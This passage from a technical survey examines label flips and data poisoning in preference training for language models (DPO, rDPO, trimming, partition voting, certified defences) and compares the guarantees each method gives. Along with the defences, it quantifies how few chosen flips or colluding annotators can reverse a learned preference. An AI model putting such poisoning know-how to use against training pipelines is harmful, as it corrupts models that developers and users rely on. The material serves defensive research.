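$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}.$$

The result requires a log-linear policy with bounded features and weights, bounded rewards that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and responses sampled from the starting model. The feature differences in the data must also span every direction. Otherwise, the bound gains a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of $N$.

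$\kappa$ measures coverage by comparing how much the features vary under any policy in the class with how much they vary under the starting model, in the direction where that variation is smallest. If some combination of features never varies under the starting model, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. $\gamma$ is the smallest slope the sigmoid can have over the allowed range of rewards, and it can be tiny. $1/\gamma$ is about 57 when $\beta$ times the largest unnormalised log-score is 1, and about 3,000 when that product is 2. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales, but not for predicting the error on a real dataset.

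At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, rDPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same bound as DPO on clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues extend the parameter estimate to neural networks, but the error bound for these networks contains a term that does not shrink as the dataset grows. The full guarantee applies only to fixed features, as do the flip counts from the convex programme.

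### Using the wrong flip rate

If the true flip rate is $q$ and the developer assumes $\varepsilon$, the expected slope at zero is $(1-2q)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times its clean value. Some of the shrinkage remains if the assumed rate is too low, while a rate that is too high exaggerates whatever preference is in the labels. In the length example, a developer who assumes 30% flips when there are none gets a slope of 150 instead of 60, and the fitted weight on length rises from 0.47 to about 1.31.

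The error can be worse on clear-cut pairs. If annotators give the same answer 95% of the time on some kind of comparison, and the developer assumes that 10% of labels are flipped, the corrected target is $(0.95 - 0.1)/0.8$, or about 106%, which no finite margin can produce.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used simulations with a linear reward to measure the added error from assuming flips when there are none. On data without flips, the relative error of the estimated weights was 0.162 for plain DPO and 0.445 for rDPO with an assumed flip rate above zero.

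Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation. Of the values they tried on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), 0.1 gave the best accuracy on test pairs. Accuracy is a weak guide to $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ mostly affects the size of the margins and not their signs. The held-out labels also normally come from the same annotators, so they contain the same errors.

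### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors that are more common when the two options are close in strength, and describes this as more realistic than uniform noise. If the flip rate in the length example is 20% for small-difference pairs and zero for large-difference pairs, the average rate is 10% and the expected slope is 56. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for the flips gives 70, which is too high even though the average rate is right.

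That error is modest because the flips still don't depend on which response is longer. When they do, the correction can increase the error. In the earlier example of hurried annotators, 100 mistakes in favour of longer responses, an error rate of 10%, produced the entire slope of 60. The slope should be zero, but rDPO raises it to 75 even when given the exact error rate.

Luo and colleagues tested the same kind of failure by making label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The direction of the estimated weight vector determines how the model trades one feature against another. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the error in that direction was 0.592 for rDPO and 0.591 for DPO, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on the correct labels. rDPO had a lower relative error than DPO (0.556 compared with 0.666), but only because it estimated the vector's length more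 accurately.

Another approach is to estimate a flip probability for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which a pair has no influence when its estimated probability is 50%, and can push the model towards the opposite of the recorded label when the estimate is above 50%. This helps only if the estimates are good, and it is hard to tell from a single label whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the true reward margin $m$, and starts from even odds that the label is flipped, will misjudge whether it is flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|m|})$. For a large-difference pair in the length example, this minimum is 38%. Identifying every flip in a dataset of $N$ pairs requires margins of around $\log N$. For 100,000 pairs, that is a margin of about 11.5, at which honest annotators would choose the same response 99.999% of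 the time.

### Tests with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss, rDPO, on film reviews, using 10,000 training pairs and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. The setting was favourable because they had discarded close pairs beforehand and all the flips were random.

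More recent tests by other groups found smaller benefits. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's preferred answer. Before any preference training, the figure was 40.2%.

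| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| IPO (squared loss instead of logistic) | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| Dr. DPO (less sensitive to high-loss pairs) | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

CompassDPO does not use a flip rate. After the first 30% of training, it mixes in the reversed loss for a few pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, and it softly caps the largest losses in each batch. Its win rate at 30% flips is 13 points above DPO's, but it was already 16 points ahead with no added flips, so the added noise explains little of the lead. Between 0% and 30% flips, CompassDPO lost 4.8 points and DPO lost 2.4, but DPO had improved much less over the untrained model to begin with. CompassDPO kept about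 three quarters of its improvement, Dr. DPO kept about the same share, and DPO and rDPO each kept a little over 40%.

The gap between rDPO and DPO shrank from 2.3 points without added flips to 1.1 points with 30% added flips, though a noise correction should widen it. Liu and colleagues used the settings recommended in each baseline's paper and do not say whether rDPO received the true flip rate. They report one figure per setting without error bars, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

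Luo and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback with three random seeds. They then used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means no loss of quality.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
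| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The correction recovered about 85% of what DPO lost at 10% flips, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. The sample-size formula predicts this decline. At 30% flips, 19,852 labels carry only as much information as about 3,200 clean ones, and no reweighting can restore the rest.

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, lowers the weight of pairs whose labels the partly trained model contradicts. It beat DPO on clean labels at every flip rate, but it also won 52.8% of comparisons with no added flips, so some of its advantage must come from something other than handling those flips. It lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and of 11% to 13% of the others.

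rDPO's gains may instead come from its larger updates. Its gradient weights are always larger than DPO's, and cDPO's are always smaller. When Liu and colleagues trained three larger models without adding flips, the win rates followed the same order. On Llama-3-8B, cDPO won 59.5% of comparisons, DPO 69.2% and rDPO 82.1%. The data may already contain many wrong labels, or one pass at a low learning rate may have left DPO undertrained. If DPO was undertrained, larger updates would help even with perfect labels. Comparing rDPO with DPO at a higher learning rate would separate the two explanations, but neither group reports doing this.

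### Why the correction fails against chosen flips

After 61 chosen flips in the length example, the slope at zero is −1. The robust loss divides this slope by $1-2\varepsilon$, which gives −1.14 if the developer knows that exactly 6.1% of the labels are wrong and −2.5 if the developer assumes 30%. The slope stays negative for every permitted $\varepsilon$. The robust loss is still convex when the features are fixed, so the fitted weight is negative too. With many features, the correction multiplies the whole gradient at zero by one positive factor, so its direction doesn't change.

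Random noise also makes chosen flips more effective. If 30% of the labels in the example reverse at random, the average slope drops to 24, and 25 further chosen flips make it negative. rDPO meets the theory's standard for handling 30% random flips because it restores the average slope to 60. But each chosen flip now lowers the corrected slope by 2.5 instead of 1, so 25 chosen flips, or 2.5% of the dataset, still reverse the preference. Yang and colleagues observe that earlier work on robust DPO mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data rather than chosen flips.

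### Errors that cluster by annotator

Independence can fail without any intent to manipulate the model. Suppose 20 annotators label 50 pairs each, and each annotator has a 10% chance of misreading the instructions and reversing all 50 labels. Every label still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the expected number of flips is still 100. With independent flips, the standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 9.5.$$

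Here the number of flips is 50 times the number of confused annotators, so the standard deviation is

$$50\sqrt{20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 67.$$

About 12% of such datasets contain no flips, and about 4% contain 250 or more. Independent flips would almost never produce either result. Complete clustering multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of the number of labels per annotator. Even with weaker clustering, where the correlation between two errors by the same annotator is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 23.

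The robust loss remains unbiased in this case, because an average over possible datasets doesn't depend on whether the errors are independent. But a developer trains on only one dataset. If it contains no confused annotators, correcting for 10% flips raises the slope in the length example from 60 to 75. If it contains five, the correction raises the slope from about 30 to 37.5. The suboptimality bound does need independence, because it counts $N$ labels as $N$ separate pieces of evidence. Collecting more labels from the same 20 people does not reduce the variation in the flipped share between datasets. With 100,000 labels, its standard deviation is still 6.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 if the errors were independent.

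The damage from confused annotators depends on how pairs are assigned. If pairs are assigned at random, a confused annotator reverses a mixture of labels whose effects largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the length slope rises only from about 7 to about 10. If one annotator labels all 50 pairs on a medical topic, the model has a 10% chance of learning the opposite of the right preference on that topic. Independent flips at the same rate would almost never reverse a clear preference there.

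### Checks before relying on a correction

A developer can test the random-flip assumptions by having careful annotators relabel a random sample of pairs. About 900 pairs are enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within two percentage points. The estimate should use only pairs on which several careful annotators agree, so that honest disagreement isn't counted as flips, but it may then miss a higher error rate on pairs whose responses are close in quality. The pattern of errors is more informative than their total. If errors are more common on one topic, when the longer response won, or when the preferred response appeared first on the screen, a single $\varepsilon$ is the wrong correction.

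Collecting repeated labels for the same comparisons gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$. Under the random-flip model, labels for every type of comparison disagree with the majority answer at a rate of at least $\varepsilon$, because flips alone would produce that much disagreement. If annotators agree with the majority answer 97% of the time on the clearest comparisons, a uniform flip rate cannot exceed 3%.

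Annotator identifiers can be used to check for clustering. In the length example, each annotator with 50 random pairs should choose the longer response about 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A much wider spread means that errors or habits differ between annotators. In that case, retraining on samples that include or leave out all of an annotator's labels together gives a more realistic range for the result than sampling labels one by one.

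Scoring the pairs with an existing reward model is cheaper, but the results are easy to misread. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular preference datasets, the rejected response scores at least as high as the preferred one. It would be a mistake to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 on that basis, because some of those pairs are close calls and the reward model is wrong on others. In the length example, the correctly fitted model disagrees with 40% of the labels even though none of them is flipped. The scores are more useful for comparing annotators, topics and batches, where a sudden rise in disagreement shows which labels to inspect by hand.

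## Training methods that allow for chosen flips

A method that allows for chosen flips has to work for every set of up to $K$ flipped labels. No method can do this perfectly, because flipping some labels can make different sets of honest labels identical.

### The error that more data cannot remove

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter response, split 500 to 500, and knows that someone may have reversed up to 10% of the labels. The annotators may have split evenly, or they may have preferred the longer response in 600 pairs or in only 400, with 100 labels then reversed to make the split even. The data are the same in all three cases, so any training method produces the same model. However, the true Bradley-Terry margin in favour of the longer response could be 0, 0.41 or −0.41. An estimate of 0 can be wrong by 0.41, and no method can guarantee a smaller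 error.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the share of flips stays the same. With 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 flips still turn a 60–40 preference into an even split. More data helps when the number of flips is fixed, for example because a dishonest annotator has time to label only 50 pairs.

Random flips, which the robust DPO loss corrects for, don't create this ambiguity. A 10% flip rate changes a 60–40 preference to 58–42 on average, which enough data will still distinguish from an even split.

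Flipping a label a second time restores it, so if changing the direction the received labels favour would take more flips than the number of labels that could be wrong, the original labels favoured the same direction. In the length example, if at most 59 of the 1,000 received labels are wrong, the original labels must also have favoured longer responses, and ordinary training gets the direction right. If as many as 61 may be wrong, no method can tell which direction the original labels favoured.

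### Bounding the lost reward

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct training methods that allow for chosen flips and prove a bound on how much reward the resulting policy can lose. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a share $\varepsilon$ of its records in any way, which includes flipping labels and altering the features of the responses.

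The records compare trajectories, which are sequences of $H$ states and actions. A prompt with one complete response is a trajectory with $H = 1$. The reward is a linear function of known, fixed features.

The method begins with a trimmed fit, which looks for the weights and the subset of $(1-\varepsilon)N$ pairs that together make the labels in the subset most probable. There are too many subsets to check them all, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the pairs whose labels the current weights predict best and refitting the weights to those pairs. If the features may be corrupted too, it first rescales them and filters out outliers.

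A trimmed fit can reinforce whatever preference the data already contains. On the original labels in the length example, trimming 6.1% of the pairs removes 61 large-difference pairs in which the shorter response won and raises the fitted weight from 0.47 to about 0.83. After 61 chosen flips, the ordinary fit gives a weight of about −0.008. Trimming from there removes pairs in which the longer response won and lowers the weight to about −0.28. The bounds allow such errors because they only limit how fast the error grows with $\varepsilon$.

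If the data covers the feature space well, the developer can then use the fitted reward directly. Otherwise, Mandal and colleagues collect all the rewards that explain the labels nearly as well as the fitted one, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in that set. They reduce this search to offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset of numerical rewards and already has algorithms that tolerate corrupted data. The method runs such an algorithm repeatedly with different candidate rewards and uses the results to choose the next candidate.

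The table gives the bound on lost reward under three coverage conditions. The last column is calculated from the rates, with everything except $\varepsilon$ held fixed.

| Coverage condition | What the data must contain | Growth of the bound for small $\varepsilon$ | Effect of cutting $\varepsilon$ from 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Variation in every direction of feature space | Nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ | Falls to about a third |
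| Low relative condition number | Variation wherever the best policy's features vary | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | Falls to about 71% |
| The previous condition plus a bounded generalised coverage ratio | Also good coverage of the best policy's average features | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Falls to half |

Mandal and colleagues note that most of their bounds have the form $g(\varepsilon) + c/\sqrt{N}$. Only the second term shrinks as the dataset grows, as the ambiguity argument implies.

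The strongest result needs conditions that a large reward model can't meet. The variance of the feature differences must be at least $5\varepsilon$ in every direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, as Mandal and colleagues assume, the total variance is at most 4, so with $n$ features, some direction has a variance of at most $4/n$. With 4,096 features, $\varepsilon$ can't exceed about 0.02%, or 19 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. The proof also needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, which is around 100 billion here. With ten features, $\varepsilon$ can reach 8% and the proof needs a few thousand pairs, depending on constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

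Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left tests on language models to future work.

### Removing the pairs that matter most

In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues start from the fact that a flip shifts the gradient of log-linear DPO by a constant vector. The length of that vector is the pair's impact score:

$$s_i = \beta\,\|\delta_i\|_2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the feature difference. Reversing a label changes only the sign of $\delta_i$, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change the scores. A developer can compute them once, before training.

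*Trim-K* removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It isn't designed to find wrong labels, and a high score isn't evidence of one. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps every pair but lowers the weight of the top $K$. Among these, the pair with rank $r$ gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how gradual the reduction is. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, $K$ is 48,000 and $\tau$ is 20,000, so the highest-ranked pair has a weight of about 0.09 and the top 48,000 pairs keep about 38% of their combined weight.

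Both methods aim to stay close to the model that DPO would have produced from all the clean labels. The gap between the two gradients has two parts:

- The *defence bias* is the change that trimming would cause even if every label were correct.
- The *surviving attack effect* comes from flipped pairs that remain after trimming.

Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest score. For Trim-K, the two parts are at most

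$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

These bounds hold for every set of up to $K$ flips, whereas the certificates for fixed features each rule out one target. But plain DPO has a similar bound without any defence. $K$ flips can shift its average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which also appears in the bound on the defence bias. The guarantee that a defender can compute from the scores is therefore never better for Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K than for plain DPO. The actual defence bias may be far below its bound, but calculating it requires the clean labels.

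The theory requires a minimum curvature $\mu$ in the loss to turn a bound on the gradient error into a bound on the trained model. If the gradient error is at most $\Delta$, the weights then stay within $\Delta/\mu$ of the clean ones, however long training lasts. Without a minimum curvature, the same error could push the weights further away at every step. The logistic loss flattens out at large margins, so Yang and colleagues assume that training stays within a fixed region around the reference model.

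The resulting bound can be very loose. Yang and colleagues' main experiment has 384 features and $K/N = 0.3$. If $c$ is the highest score left after trimming, the surviving attack term is $0.43c$, while the curvature in the flattest direction is at most $c^2/1536$. Since $c$ can't exceed 2, the bound on the distance between the two sets of weights is at least 329. For Trim-K, they measured distances of 8 when the flips hit the highest-impact pairs and 32 when the flips had a specific target.

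The guarantee also requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips, which a defender has to find out some other way.

### Tests with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using frozen features from a small text-embedding model. They flipped 48,000 labels, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean policy and each trained policy, averaged over 5,000 prompts with 100 candidate responses each. The divergence is zero if the two policies assign the same probabilities.

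The targeted flips push the policy towards the mirror image of the clean policy across the reference model. In the table, "penalty" means the quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
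| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO with the true flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall in divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, is against an attack that ranks pairs the same way as the defence, so trimming removes exactly the 48,000 flipped pairs. When Yang and colleagues trimmed the same number of pairs from clean data, the divergence was also 0.018, so all the remaining divergence is bias introduced by the defence.

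Against targeted flips, trimming alone left the policy further from the clean policy than using no defence. Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, discarding 20,232 wrong labels and 27,768 correct ones, so the share of wrong labels fell only from 30% to about 25%.

Adding the penalty lowers the divergence to 0.1176. DPO with the same penalty but no trimming reaches 0.1296, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on trimming, which reduces the divergence by a further 9%. Removing the same number of pairs at random, among those with nonzero impact, gave a divergence about 0.009 higher than trimming by score, so the ranking helps somewhat. On clean data and under random flips, however, random removal did slightly better.

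The methods designed for random noise do badly against targeted flips. rDPO is the best method in the table under random flips, but under targeted ones it has nearly four times the divergence of plain DPO. Dr. DPO does about as badly, probably because it reduces the influence of pairs with a high loss, which may be the unflipped pairs once the model has started to fit the flipped labels.

WDPO and KLDPO, which are designed to handle differences between the training data and later use, have the lowest divergence from the clean policy under targeted flips. But that divergence hardly varies between columns and is about 0.09 even without flips. A method that ignored the labels would also have the same divergence in every column, so this test can't show whether WDPO and KLDPO resist attacks or just learn less from the labels. The test also doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

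### Why trimming can do harm at small budgets

The length example shows both drawbacks of trimming. If the defender removes all 500 large-difference pairs, flips among them no longer matter. But in the remaining pairs, a length difference of only 0.2 goes with a 60–40 split, so the fitted weight rises from 0.47 to about 2.03 even if every label is correct. The remaining slope is 10, and each flip lowers it by 0.2, so 51 flips now reverse the weight, compared with 61 before trimming. Fewer flips are needed because trimming also removes evidence from unflipped pairs that an attacker would otherwise have had to cancel.

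The defence introduces bias whether or not anyone attacks, so the bias matters most when the attack is small. Yang and colleagues tested this on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with targeted flips and three random seeds. The table gives the results for the Stanford data. These results compare only two responses per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as the earlier results.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
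|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |

At 5%, the penalty doubles the divergence, because the bias it introduces is larger than the damage it prevents. The same happened on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, where the penalty was still harmful at 10%. Trim-K without the penalty did not beat plain DPO on any of the three datasets at any budget. Most published attacks that flipped only labels used 5% or less, the range where these defences perform worst.

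Choosing $K$ is also a problem. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues varied the assumed $K$ from 0 to 32% of the dataset. Without the penalty, larger values generally made the result worse, including values above the true number of flips, where the guarantee applies. With the penalty, the choice of $K$ made little difference. They also selected $K$ by comparing each policy with the clean policy, which a real defender would not have. For Trim-K without the penalty, this procedure chose no trimming in eight of nine runs.

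### Voting between separately trained models

Partition voting gives a guarantee without assuming anything about features. The developer splits the preference pairs into disjoint parts, trains one reward model on each part and takes a vote across the models to decide which of two responses is better. Each label belongs to only one part, so flipping it can change at most one model. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed this defence in 2021, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe its guarantee.

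Suppose 101 models vote 75 to 26 for the first response. Each flip can move at most one vote to the second response, so after 24 flips the vote is at worst 51 to 50 and the first response still wins. Changing the result takes at least 25 flips, even if the attacker knows everything about the models and chooses the best labels to flip.

The models can be full networks that learn their own features. The proof only requires that parts of the data with no flipped labels produce the same models as before, so training has to be repeatable, with fixed random seeds. The developer must also split the data without using the labels. Otherwise, a flip could move a pair from one part to another and affect two models. If each annotator's labels all go into the same part, the guarantee covers a number of annotators instead of a number of labels.

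The drawback is that this method needs many models. Even a unanimous vote among 101 models withstands only 50 flips, whether the dataset has 1,000 pairs or 100,000. To withstand flips in a share $\varepsilon$ of a dataset of $N$ pairs, a developer needs at least $2\varepsilon N$ models, which leaves at most $1/(2\varepsilon)$ pairs for each, however large the dataset is. That limit is 50 pairs per model for flips in 1% of the dataset and 500 for flips in 0.1%. Training and running hundreds or thousands of reward models is expensive, and each one is probably less accurate than a model trained on all the data.

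In the length example, 101 models would get about ten pairs each. Roughly 70% of them would learn a preference for longer responses, so the vote would be about 70 to 31 and would withstand 19 flips, compared with 59 for the single model trained on all 1,000 pairs. With one pair each, 1,000 models would vote 600 to 400 and withstand at least 99 flips, because a pair with a large length difference would no longer count for more than any other. Training each model on one pair works here only because one pair is enough to learn the sign of one feature.

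The guarantee applies to one comparison at a time. If the models vote on a fixed list of new comparisons, and every vote has a wide enough margin to withstand $K$ flips, then $K$ flips in the original data also can't change a language model trained on the results. In practice, some votes will be close, so the guarantee may not extend to the language model.

### Counting the flips that each model withstands

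The voting certificate makes the worst-case assumption that a single flip can change any model's vote. *EnsembleCert*, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues introduced in April 2026, instead calculates how many flips it takes to change each model's vote. For a choice between two responses, it sorts the majority models by this number and adds up the smallest values, since an attacker would pick the models that take the fewest flips. If the vote is 75 to 26, an attacker must change at least 25 of the majority models. If every majority model takes at least 4 flips to change, the attack takes at least 100 flips, so the vote withstands 99. With more than two options, the calculation becomes a knapsack problem, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve in polynomial time.

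Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each model withstands using ScaLabelCert, their exact method for very wide networks. One version uses a support vector machine, a classifier that normally gives some training examples more weight than others. They prove that if the penalty for misclassified examples is small enough, every example gets the same weight whatever the labels are. They can then find the fewest flips that would change the answer by sorting the labels by their contribution to it, which depends on how similar each example is to the question.

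They tested both methods on standard image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of 10 models withstood 219 flips for half of the images it classified correctly, and an ensemble of 1,000 models withstood 173. The older certificate can't guarantee more than 5 flips with only 10 votes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an ensemble of 12 models withstood 356 flips and one of 1,200 withstood 82. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also trained a single model on all the data, and it had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same kind of model. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers a given number of flips. On CIFAR-10, some images remained certified with up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

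Splitting the data may reduce robustness if the model is already hard to change, because each part has fewer labels for an attacker to outweigh and the attacker only has to change the models trained on a majority of the parts. Voting among the models is still useful when nobody can calculate how many flips a single model withstands, as with a fully fine-tuned language model.

These tighter guarantees are limited in scale and accuracy. ScaLabelCert is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, the output can differ from the theory by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, and the certificates don't account for this error. The version based on kernel regression needs a similarity score for every two training examples. For 100,000 preference pairs, that is 10 billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues could run it without splitting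 the data only on a small task with two digits.

The support vector machine avoids that drawback, but it needs very strong regularisation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not give the best accuracy on clean data, but they report that accuracy remains competitive. Their CIFAR-10 models add only linear layers to frozen features from a network trained without labels, so they are linear models on fixed features, like the model in the fewest-flips calculation. They did not test on preference data.

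### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Method | Flips it allows for | Assumption about features | What the developer must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO loss | Random, at one rate | Fixed, for the full guarantee | The flip rate | Bound on lost reward that shrinks with more data; none for chosen flips |
| Trimmed fit of Mandal and colleagues | Any change to a share $\varepsilon$ of records | Fixed and known, with a linear reward | An upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and that coverage is adequate | Bound on lost reward that does not shrink to zero with more data |
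| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Up to $K$ chosen flips | Fixed, with a log-linear policy | An upper limit on $K$, and that training stays in a bounded region | Bound on distance from the clean policy, often very loose |
| Partition voting | Chosen flips | None | That training is repeatable | A number of flips that cannot change a given answer, at most half the number of models |
| EnsembleCert | Chosen flips | Depends on how the developer certifies each model | How many flips each model withstands | At least as many flips as partition voting |
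| ScaLabelCert on a single model | Chosen flips | A very wide network, which behaves like a fixed-feature model | The similarity between training examples and each question | The exact number of flips for a given answer, if the network is infinitely wide |

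## Converting a number of flips into a number of annotators

A bound on chosen flips assumes that one person can reverse any $K$ labels in the dataset. An annotator can reverse only the labels on the pairs they receive, so the bound overstates what one person can do. It also doesn't measure how likely the flips are to happen together. Fifty independent mistakes are very unlikely to all favour shorter answers, but one annotator can produce fifty such flips with a single decision. The clustered honest errors discussed earlier are dependent in the same way, though unintentional.

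### From 61 flips to a few people

Suppose the developer randomly assigns the 1,000 pairs in the length example to 20 annotators, 50 pairs each. Each annotator receives about 25 large-difference pairs and honestly prefers the longer response in 15 of them. Those 15 labels are the ones worth flipping, because each flip lowers the slope by 1. Reversing the weight takes 61 flips, and four annotators have only about 60 such labels between them, so a fifth is needed. One person who labelled 250 pairs would have about 75 such labels and could supply all 61 flips alone.

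Using the fewest annotators takes more flips than the minimum. A dishonest annotator has no reason to leave the small-difference pairs alone, and reversing the 15 in which the longer response won lowers the slope by another 3. Each annotator can then lower it by 18, so four are enough. Together they make about 120 flips, twice the minimum, and lower the slope by 72. The number of annotators needed also depends on which pairs each one receives. In a typical random assignment, the three annotators with the most useful pairs could lower the slope by about 67, enough to reverse the weight.

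When the features are fixed, defenders can turn the sorted sum for flips into a lower bound on the number of annotators. They add up how far each annotator's useful flips would move the gradient, then count annotators from the largest total downwards. Dividing a flip certificate by the workload gives a valid but weaker bound. In the length example, the weight stays positive after any 59 flips, which covers one annotator with 50 labels but not two annotators with 100 between them. The totals by annotator show that no two annotators could normally reverse the weight.

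### Who labels which pairs

Assignment matters even more for narrow goals. In the earlier medicine example, flipping five of 24 labels reversed the learned preference, even after unrelated pairs had enlarged the dataset to 100,000 pairs. Under random assignment, though, colluders cannot choose which pairs they label, so they must make up about 21% of the annotators to expect to receive five of the 24. That is five people out of 20, but about 417 out of the 2,000 who would label 100,000 pairs at 50 each. The number of colluders needed therefore grows with the workforce, even though the number of flips needed stays at five.

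This protection holds only on average, because five particular annotators do hold the necessary labels and a worst-case bound has to account for them. The protection disappears if the developer sends every medical question to one specialist or lets annotators pick their own tasks.

In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, Dawson and Polikar (2021) describe two ways a dataset can end up with many dishonest labels. In a "data flooding" attack, one labeler supplies far more labels than the honest ones do. In a "multiple adversaries" attack, many dishonest labelers each supply an ordinary number. Limiting the number of labels per person helps against the first. In the length example, a limit of 50 raises the number of people needed from one to about four, if nobody can open several accounts.

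### What majority voting changes

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority answer. Suppose three annotators label each pair, the developer draws them at random from a large pool, and a share $c$ of the pool colludes. If all honest annotators would agree on a pair, the colluders decide it only when they fill at least two of the three places, which has probability

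$$3c^2(1-c) + c^3.$$

With $c = 20\%$ this is 10.4%. With a single label per pair, the same colluders would decide 20%.

Voting can instead increase the colluders' effect on pairs where honest annotators disagree. Let $h$ be the probability that an honest annotator picks the side the colluders want. A random member of the pool then picks that side with probability $p = c + (1-c)h$, and the majority of three picks it with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. With $h = 40\%$ and 20% colluders, $p$ is 52%. The colluders' side wins 53.0% of these pairs, compared with 35.2% if everyone is honest. With one label per pair, its share would rise from 40% to 52%, so voting increases the shift from 12 percentage points to almost 18.

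| Labels per pair | Pairs colluders decide when honest annotators agree | Wins for the colluders' side, everyone honest | Wins with 20% colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% | 53.7% |

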